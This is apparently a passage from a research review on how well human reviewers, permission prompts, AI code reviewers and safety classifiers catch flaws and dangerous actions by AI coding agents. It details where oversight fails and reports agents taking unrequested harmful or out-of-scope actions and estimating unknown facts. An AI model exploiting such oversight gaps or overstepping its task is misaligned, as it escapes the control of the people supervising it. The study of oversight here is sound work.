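The table applies this formula to the rates from the two experiments. Braz and colleagues did not form such groups, so every column after the first is a calculation.

| Flaw and instruction | One reviewer | Two | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection, no security instruction | 65% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
| Unchecked number, no security instruction | 21% | 38% | 70% | 91% |
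| Logged password, no security instruction | 3% | 6% | 14% | 26% |
| Logged password, told to look for security | 46% | 71% | 96% | over 99% |

For the SQL injection, a second reviewer adds only 23 percentage points to the first one's 65, because the second often finds what the first already found. For the logged password, one reviewer with the instruction does better than ten without it. The 3% detection rate without the instruction is based on a single successful reviewer and could easily be several points off. Even if the true rate were 5%, ten uninstructed reviewers would have only a 40% chance of catching the flaw.

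The formula gives too high a result when people apply it to an average over different flaws. If a change contains both the SQL injection and the unchecked number, one reviewer finds 43% of the two flaws on average, and putting 0.43 into the formula gives 68% for two reviewers. Treating each flaw separately gives 88% and 38%, an average of 63%. The five-point difference is the covariance that Ghanem describes.

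These figures also depend on the reviewers being strangers drawn from a pool of volunteers. Two colleagues may have learned from the same people and share the habit of leaving security to somebody else. The second may also check less carefully after seeing that the first has approved. Even without these effects, finding hard flaws may take many reviewers. Braz and colleagues report that the researchers who hired the 30 developers thought manual security review could be impractical, because several people have to inspect a piece of code to find one vulnerability.

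*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment with 106 participants in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. If a tool shows everyone the files in the same order, two approvers may both give the last file the least attention.

### Security defects caught and missed in Chromium OS

Experiments with planted flaws give clean detection rates, but only for small, artificial changes. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) used real changes, comparing 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. People carried out all of these reviews between 2011 and 2019 on code for Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system.

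The two numbers do not mean that reviewers catch 58% of security defects. The researchers found the successful reviews by searching comments for security-related words, and traced the failures back from defects in the project's bug tracker. The proportion depends on how well each search worked, and it leaves out any defect nobody has discovered yet. The design is suited to showing how the successful reviews differ from the failures.

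Nine features distinguished the groups in a statistical model. These are the most relevant here, with their odds ratios. A ratio above one means the feature was associated with catching the defect.

| Feature of the review | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| The change was a bug fix | 4.55 |
| The reviewer had done a larger share of the file's earlier reviews | 1.83 |
| The review took longer from start to finish | 1.01 |
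| The reviewer had done more reviews in total | 0.99 |
| The change touched more directories | 0.76 |
| More reviewers took part | 1.04 (not significant) |

The features have different units, so most of these ratios can't be compared by size. The ratio of 1.01 for time, for instance, is per unit of time, so its effect could add up over a long review. As with the GitHub interval, that time includes periods when nobody was reading.

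Reviewers who were familiar with the particular file were more likely to catch the defect, while those who had done many reviews overall were more likely to miss it. Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers may be tired or hurried, or that reviewing ordinary code does not build security skills. Busy reviewers may also receive the hardest changes. Whatever the reason, an approver's history with the file is better evidence of expertise than their total number of reviews.

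The result for the number of reviewers is consistent with the doubts about independence, but it does not prove that extra reviewers are useless. A project may assign more reviewers to changes that already look risky, which would hide a benefit.

The kind of defect mattered a lot. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, but only 8 of 66 faults in access control and 9 of 81 failures to check input, the family of flaws that Braz and colleagues planted in 2021. Paul and colleagues explain that a reviewer can spot a dangerous function from a few lines, while the other defects require running the program or understanding much more of it. The search method probably exaggerates the contrast, because its keywords included the names of some dangerous functions. The pattern is still plausible, and it suggests that reviewers who read only the changed lines are most likely to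 miss defects that depend on the rest of the program.

### Code labelled as machine-written

In these studies, people had written all the code under review. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers behave differently when they believe a machine wrote the code. Its 32 practitioners, from 20 organisations, each had four Python files to review, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. Someone who took the full ten minutes on an average file would be reviewing about 460 lines an hour, close to the upper limit from Cisco.

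All the code was human-written. The researchers took it from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, then labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one. Any difference in behaviour should therefore come from the label, not the code.

An eye tracker recorded how long participants' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between rests. Participants spent longer on labelled code, by about 5 seconds (a third) for one six-line passage and about 15 seconds (60%) for a more complex 25-line passage. The length of the jumps did not change, which suggests that people scanned the code in the same way but took more time. Of the 32 participants, 20 said the label had not affected how they evaluated the code, although their attention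 tended to shift towards the labelled passages.

This is some evidence that reviewers don't automatically approve AI code. It is weak evidence about normal work, though, because the participants knew their eyes were being tracked and the session lasted only an hour. Automation bias may take weeks of reliable output to develop.

Looking at code for longer also does not necessarily mean detecting more faults. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but did not measure who found them. The experiment also does not cover how AI-written code itself differs from human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-authored pull requests.

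### Reviewers who start from an AI's comments

AI can also review code, with a human reading its comments before approving. Tufano and colleagues tested this with 29 developers, all but one of them professionals, who carried out 72 reviews. The researchers planted 48 issues across 12 Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, which they did not present as AI-written. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain, and the rest were functional errors.

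The experiment had three conditions with 24 reviews each. In the first, reviewers worked unaided. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT Plus at the time. In the third, the researchers wrote a list of all the planted issues and presented it to reviewers as AI output.

Unaided reviewers found a median of 50% of the planted issues, and reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments also found 50%. The AI had already identified 42% on average, so the humans added little to its list. The aided reviewers reported more issues in total, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7 for unaided reviewers, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the planted issues as more severe than the additional ones from GPT-4. Judging these reviews by their number of comments would therefore overstate how much the AI helped.

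Starting from the AI's comments did not save time either. Unaided reviews took 42 minutes on average and AI-assisted ones 56, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewers were about equally confident with and without the AI's comments. More experienced developers were more confident in their reviews but not significantly better at finding the planted issues.

Tufano and colleagues warn that 24 reviews per condition may be too few to detect a real effect. But where reviewers looked helps explain the result. Those who started from the AI's comments concentrated on the lines it flagged, while unaided reviewers commented on more varied parts of the code. Two approvers who start from the same AI review are therefore likely to examine more of the same code, so the second approval adds less. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's comments only after the human has finished,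 much as Ghanem recommends recording one's own judgement first.

The unaided reviews also give a rough check on the benchmark from inspection research. The 12 programs averaged about 250 lines, so a 42-minute review covered roughly 360 lines an hour, including time for running the program and writing comments. Reviewers found half of the planted issues at that speed, and 52% of participants in the 2021 experiment found the ordinary bug. These results suggest that one half is a reasonable detection rate for ordinary flaws in short, self-contained code. That rate is much too high for an unchecked number or a logged password when nobody has asked about security.

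AI reviewers have improved greatly since GPT-4. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best system, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments. A model from five months earlier identified 47.7%. The newer system caught 64.2% of the bugs that people discovered only after the change was merged into the main code.

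A human who starts from such a review will probably submit a better one than an unaided colleague. In the third condition of Tufano's experiment, reviewers usually kept every planted issue on the list they received. But the AI would then have found most of the reported flaws. If the human looks mainly where the AI has pointed, the approval adds little evidence about flaws the AI missed, which are the ones where a separate human check would be most valuable.

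Human and AI reviewers also seem to share some weaknesses. The systems that Yang and colleagues tested did worse on large changes and on bugs that required reasoning beyond the immediate code, and their performance fell by up to 25.5% on one company's private code. Chromium OS reviewers missed more defects when a change touched many directories or the defect depended on a wider context. Multiplying a human's miss rate by an AI's would therefore underestimate how often both miss a defect, particularly on large changes.

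## A company that doubled its code output with AI

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers and asked them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells a customer-support platform and sets no limit on its developers' use of AI tools. It reached the target in the tenth month. By then, people were reviewing a smaller share of its code, and more of their reviews contained no comments.

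### The design of the study

Developers started using AI in different months. He and his colleagues measured how each developer's monthly pull requests changed after starting, relative to developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. The comparison shows a causal effect if the adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other developers' output. The adopters' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports this assumption. But developers chose when to start, so if some also began working harder that month, AI would look more effective than it was.

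Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with use. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 by April 2026. They see strong causal evidence that AI raised output but consider the size of the increase uncertain, because two stricter methods put the average effect at 14% and 18%, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The raw average rose from 21 to 44 pull requests a month per active developer, but that increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company.

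The evidence on review is weaker. Comparisons between AI-written and other pull requests are correlational because they rely on a label the company applies. The trends in review are only descriptive because they come from one company, with no comparison group. The company was also changing its review process, and late in the study it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The trends therefore cannot show how much of the shift came from reviewers' choices and how much from the company's.

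### Load per reviewer

| Measure | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with substantive review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with only silent approval | about 50% | about 50% |
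| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The calculations below are rough because the figures are rounded and may not all cover exactly the same months. Pull requests per reviewer rose by a factor of 3.1 / 1.5, or about 2.1. Silent approvals rose from 50 / (39 + 50), or 56% of human reviews, to 50 / (21 + 50), or 70%. The 21% and 50% shares add up to 71% instead of the reported 68%, so the 70% result could be anywhere from 69% to 74%.

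Although the substantive share nearly halved, the number of substantive reviews grew. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number with a substantive review rose by a factor of 3.1 × 21 / 39, or about 1.7. Substantive reviews per reviewer rose only about 10%, while silent approvals per reviewer doubled. This agrees with a direct count by He and colleagues, in which the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have kept commenting about as much as before and approved most of the additional work without comment.

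The pull requests also became longer. The average number of lines each developer changed per month rose from 5,246 to 12,505, a factor of 2.4. The numbers of developers and reviewers grew at about the same pace, so the lines per reviewer also rose by a factor of about 2.4. Multiplying the growth in median size by the growth in load would give a factor of 3.6, but this is a worse guide because medians do not add up to totals.

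At 200 lines an hour, reading one developer's monthly output would have taken 26 hours before the order and 63 hours in April 2026. If everyone shared the April reviewing equally, each person would have spent about two fifths of a working month on it. Some of those lines are tests or generated files that nobody needs to read closely. Even so, people probably weren't examining all the code at the benchmark speed by the end of the study.

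Waiting times support this. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from the first commit (saved change) to completion, and this threshold then fell. But for pull requests with a substantive review, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before volume rose sharply. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around substantive human review, not by reviewing each change faster.

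### Silent approvals as evidence

A reviewer who silently approves a change may still have read it carefully. At 200 lines an hour, a 35-line change takes about ten minutes to read, and a reviewer who finds nothing wrong may have nothing to write. The reviewer may also have discussed the change with its author in person, or seen that an automated reviewer had already raised the same point. Before the order, 56% of human reviews at this company were silent, which is unremarkable given that 61% of sampled reviews in the Cisco study found no defects.

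The rise to about 70% is more informative, but it has at least two explanations. Let c be the share of human reviews in which the reviewer reads carefully, and q the chance that a careful reader writes a comment. If careless reviewers write nothing, then

share of human reviews with a comment = c × q

This share fell by about a third, from 44% to 30%. Careful reading may have become a third less common, careful readers may have become a third less likely to comment, or both may have fallen by smaller amounts. Longer changes should have given careful readers more to comment on, while automated reviewers should have left them less to add. The company's figures cannot separate these effects, so the drop does not measure how many reviewers stopped reading.

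When a reviewer gives a single approval without comment, the implied rate is more useful than the lack of comments. A comment is evidence that the reviewer looked at a particular passage, but it is little evidence that they looked at the rest of the change.

Silent approvals are also hard to count, because a person who approves hundreds of changes without commenting looks much like an automated account in the logs. He and colleagues treated frequent empty reviews as one sign of automation and checked borderline cases by hand.

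### Reverts and later fixes

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly across the company. By April 2026, AI use was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer but 1.8 times as many pull requests. If reviewers had started letting through much more bad code, the share of reverts would probably have risen.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors soon had to repair their AI-written changes. Within seven days of merging an AI-written change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) than after merging one that wasn't AI-written. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. The two effects were not significantly different.

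After the order, AI-written changes were just as likely as others to receive a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. This is good evidence against the idea that people at the company trusted code more because an AI had written it.

It is weaker evidence about whether review as a whole became shallower, because a comparison within one month cannot detect a decline that affects AI-written and other changes equally. By the end of the study, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests, which left few others for comparison.

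Reverts and quick fixes mostly reveal faults that someone notices soon. The readable password that Braz et al. planted in a log file would not stop a program from working, so the change that introduced it might never be reverted. The check on later fixes counts only those by the same author in the same repository within 14 days, so it misses a repair by a colleague or one made three months later. He et al. add that the company may have labelled safer changes as AI-written, and that neither measure covers incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

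However, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than those for new features (2.1 times) or pull requests overall (1.8 times). The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones, because they had no access to the company's list of reported bugs.

A steady revert rate also has several possible explanations. Silent approvers may have been reading carefully, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people missed. Or human review may never have prevented many reverts, which would fit the finding of Krutauz and colleagues that review measures add little to predictions of later defects. The only claim He and colleagues make is that there was no sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

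Research on public code gives a similar result. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by AI agents with the same number by people, all from popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most differences were not significant.

### Why studies of GitHub disagree

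Much of the research on AI-written pull requests uses AIDev, a public collection of changes by agents such as OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Devin. These studies often reach opposite conclusions about human review, mainly because their definitions of "review" and "author" differ.

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of the agents' pull requests in popular projects. The figure fell to 29% when they counted only projects where they could also study human-written pull requests. In those projects, people took part in reviewing nearly the same share of the agents' pull requests (30.1%) as of the human-written ones (30.8%).

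Duma and colleagues also count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they could not tell a silent approval from no review. Silent approvals count as human reviews in the study by He and colleagues, where the share of pull requests with human review fell from 89% to 68%. Under the stricter rule, the share at the same company would have fallen from 39% to 21%.

Deciding who counts as the author causes an even larger disagreement. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then checks the result could count as the agent's reviewer or as an author checking their own work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, sorted merged pull requests from 2,860 GitHub projects by who took part in the review. They used a different collection of agents' changes and averaged the results across projects.

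| Who reviewed the change | Agents' pull requests | Human-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone other than the author took part in 48% of human-written changes. For agents' changes, the figure is 65.5% if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer, and 25.4% if that developer counts as the author. The lower figure is usually safer for an oversight claim, because the developer has already accepted the plan for the change and may share its mistakes. But a developer who reads the agent's code closely may still notice problems in it, because they did not write it.

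*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds a similar split. Of the merged pull requests that a person and an AI produced together, 79% had no review or comment from anyone else. Of the pull requests that AI produced alone and that were closed without merging, only 1.3% had no review or comment from the project's contributors.

Studies also disagree about the trend. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the first and second half of each person's reviews, and comments on particular lines fell by 22% from their earliest to their latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

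Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers came to trust the agents with good reason, they approved more because of a growing backlog, or they stopped looking closely out of habit. They favour habit, partly because the people whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers would find less to criticise and approve more often. The study did not measure code quality, so it cannot rule this out.

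Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that review became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for pull requests written by humans. Both findings can be true, because more changes can be reviewed while each review becomes less thorough. The studies also cover different periods. Yu's data end in mid-2025, when the fall that Agarwal and colleagues describe was only beginning.

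Comments also give inconsistent results. Half of the agents' pull requests in the 2,860 projects had no review comments, compared with 38% of human-written ones. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code, while He and colleagues found no difference in rounds. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per line have fallen in open-source AI research code.

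### What reviewers report

Logs cannot show whether reviewers think they have read enough, but reviewers can report this in a survey. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. About 35% of those who answered the question said that at least half the time, their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. Among respondents who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said this now happened more often and 19% said less often.

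Their reasons match the load figures from the smaller company. Overly large pull requests had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. Pressure to review faster had grown for 42% and eased for 13%. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

The survey also found that 71% of respondents now focused more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent when reviewing code, while 14% disagreed that they did. This may be a sensible use of scarce time, but the experiments by Braz and colleagues suggest that an approval from someone checking the design is weak evidence about individual lines.

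Only 9% of the people invited responded, and those unhappy with code review may have been more likely to respond. The sample also included only people who had commented on the company's code platform in the previous six weeks. That excluded anyone who always approves without commenting, so the survey may understate how often people skim.

AI also writes some of the comments. Of the respondents who answered a question about how they used AI for review, 23% said they had it generate comments and post them automatically without changes, and 13% said they posted such comments by hand. If these appear under a person's name, a study of the logs could count the review as substantive although the person wrote nothing. He and colleagues tried to filter out automated text, but their filter could miss AI comments written in ordinary prose and posted from a human account. The share of pull requests with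 a substantive review written by a person could therefore be lower than 21%.

Practitioners elsewhere describe similar pressures. Agarwal and colleagues analysed a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review. A common argument was that reviewers skim when there is more code to review, and that the polished look of AI code makes them less careful. Others argued that AI handles routine checks and frees reviewers to look deeper. Some of these opinions come from companies that sell the tools, and Agarwal and colleagues present them all as hypotheses to test.

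AI review has not obviously reduced the load on reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet people who used it reported slightly more difficulty managing the volume than non-users did. This may be because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to turn to AI.

### What the automated reviewers catch

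Automated review covered most of the pull requests that people at He's company no longer reviewed, so its detection rate matters. Nobody has tested the company's own tools, but the benchmark by Yang and colleagues gives some idea of the rate. Human reviewers caught half of the benchmark's 1,000 bugs before merging, and people discovered the other half only later.

| Model behind the reviewer | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people found later |
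|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 79.6% | 64.2% |

The percentages are for bugs named in the reviewer's first five comments. The study of the company ended in April 2026, so the February model is the fairer comparison. The tools in use during 2025 were probably weaker. A review by the July model cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

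Yang and colleagues also report that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs and that humans and the best AI reviewer together catch 82.1%. The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and missed, so the 50% reflects that choice and doesn't measure how often humans catch bugs. The 82.1% depends on the same choice, because it counts all of the caught half plus the 64.2% of the missed half that the AI caught.

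These rates allow a rough estimate of the share of flaws the company caught before and after the order. If a substantive human review catches half of the flaws and a silent approval catches none, people caught about 20% of all flaws before the order (0.39 × 0.5) and about 10% by April 2026 (0.21 × 0.5). If the automated reviewers were as good as the February model, which found 47.7% of the benchmark's bugs overall, they caught about 40% by then (0.84 × 0.477). Together, people and automated reviewers would catch a little under half, up from 20% plus a small contribution from automated review before the order. If silent approvals were as careful as other reviews, the share caught by people fell less, from about 45% to 34%, and the total still rose.

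So the company's code may have become safer while people checked less of it, which would also explain the steady revert rate. But the estimate is optimistic about the automated reviewers, because it assumes that authors fix what the tools report and it uses the benchmark's detection rates, which come from open-source projects. The same reviewers did worse on the private code, where only 23% of bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects.

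Human reviewers were better at finding problems that make code hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs and reliability faults. A company that replaces human reviewers with AI may therefore see fewer crashes at first but find its code harder to change later. Neither reverts nor fixes within 14 days would reveal that later difficulty.

The automated reviewers mostly read and searched the code and rarely ran it. They sometimes accepted misleading descriptions of a change. This is a particular risk when an AI has written both the code and the description, because a reviewer that accepts the description may also accept the AI's mistake.

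## Permission prompts in a coding agent

While a coding agent works, it also runs commands on the programmer's computer. Some of these can do damage that a later review of its code would not reveal, such as deleting a database or uploading a password file. Many agents therefore use permission prompts, which show the user what the agent is about to do and let them allow or refuse it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction that the computer carries out directly), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

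Each decision leaves an entry in the log. Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, a related product, lists the main fields: the time, a sequence number, the tool, "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision. The source may be the user or a configuration setting, so an "accept" doesn't always mean a person saw the request. None of these fields records how long the prompt was on the screen. The time since the previous entry gives a rough upper limit on how long it was there, but includes time when the agent was working.

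### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people use permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters planted a flaw by replacing the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides in the user's place whether an action may go ahead.

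The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, and the rest of the table can be worked out by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have helped very little. Together they blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught only 6. People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, which is the covariance that Ghanem describes.

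A command is usually short enough to read in a few seconds, so most testers probably had time to examine the whole request. They still failed to catch most dangerous commands, and they did worse with repetition. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it did not, part of the drop could come from differences between testers who had seen 50 prompts by then and those who had seen few.

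Practitioners describe the same decline. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. These are self-reports, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

Developers who review code carefully may still be careless with permission prompts. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who did not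 (43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

### What an approval rate can show

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate is poor evidence of it, because most requests are probably safe and a careful user would approve those too.

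Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the share of safe requests that the user refuses. Then

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d)

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users never refuse a safe one, a user who catches every dangerous request would approve 99.9% of requests, and a user who approves everything would approve 100%. A user with the testers' detection rate of 13.6% would approve 99.99%. If detection fell from 17% to 5%, the approval rate would rise by about a hundredth of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice.

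Users refuse 3% of requests, or 30 in every 1,000. Under the same assumption, at most one of those 30 would be dangerous, so users must refuse at least 29 for other reasons, such as wanting the agent to try a different approach.

The 97% also leaves out commands that never produced a prompt. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Users may also grant lasting permissions without much thought. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

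### Commands and plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic concludes that people scrutinise plans more than single commands. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to object to. Users refuse 3% of single commands. If they objected to each step of a plan at the same rate, they would reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without paying any more attention to each step. Users may also reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted. Testing whether people detect danger better in plans would require planting dangerous steps in them.

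Still, the form of a request probably matters. Users know what they asked for and can compare a plan with it, whereas a single command may mean little to them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission systems, finds that plans and previews of file changes give approvers the most information. But most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line.

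The line shown in a permission prompt can be a tiny part of what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. If the script is 600 lines long, a user who reads the prompt attentively has still examined none of them, so coverage can be close to zero even for a two-word request.

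In other cases the danger lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw rows.

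Eighty volunteers each received 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The prompt showed more in some versions than in others, and each version went to 20 volunteers.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
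| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of all earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it better may have helped further, but with groups this small, that further gain could be due to chance. The fuller prompts also took longer to answer. At these speeds, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 27 minutes on short descriptions and 64 minutes on prompts with the full log. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions daily, so longer prompts would probably lead more developers to switch them off.

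### How far the 13.6% applies

Anthropic published its study to defend replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The company therefore had an interest in people scoring low and the classifier scoring high. The classifier targets irreversible or destructive actions, and "clearly dangerous" commands are probably the kind it recognises best.

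A user's main advantage over a classifier is knowing what they meant. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asked an agent to "clean up" a change would know whether they meant it to overwrite the project's history. Tests that insert commands into a tester's session do not measure that knowledge.

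The testers were also working in an environment set up for the study, with nothing of their own at risk. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some of the 910 approvals may therefore have come from people who reasonably assumed that nothing could break. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

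Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The sessions came from people's own projects, but users had chosen their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. An AI model also graded the harm.

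People did much better in a simpler setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the out-of-scope actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

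Yan's participants only had to answer prompts, which described the actions in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task. More than a third of Yan's requests were unwanted, which frequently reminded participants to stay alert. Hossain's participants, who refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompt, had more such reminders. The detection rate therefore depends heavily on the setting, and 13.6% is the better guide for an occasional dangerous command among many routine ones.

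A detection rate should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who refuses every command catches all the dangerous ones. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this study. Its earlier article reports that an older version of the classifier mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions.

False alarms matter more when danger is rare. Participants who saw the best of Hossain's prompts refused 14.2% of safe requests. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, they would refuse about 142 safe requests for every dangerous one they saw. Few developers would keep working that way, so the 75.8% detection rate would probably fall in daily use.

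### Checking the record afterwards

A person can also let the agent finish and then check its trace, the record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web to carry out tasks and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

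In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

The second study compared three summaries of the trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may partly explain the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This is a reason for caution about approving plans, since a sensible plan can hide a mistake in carrying it out.

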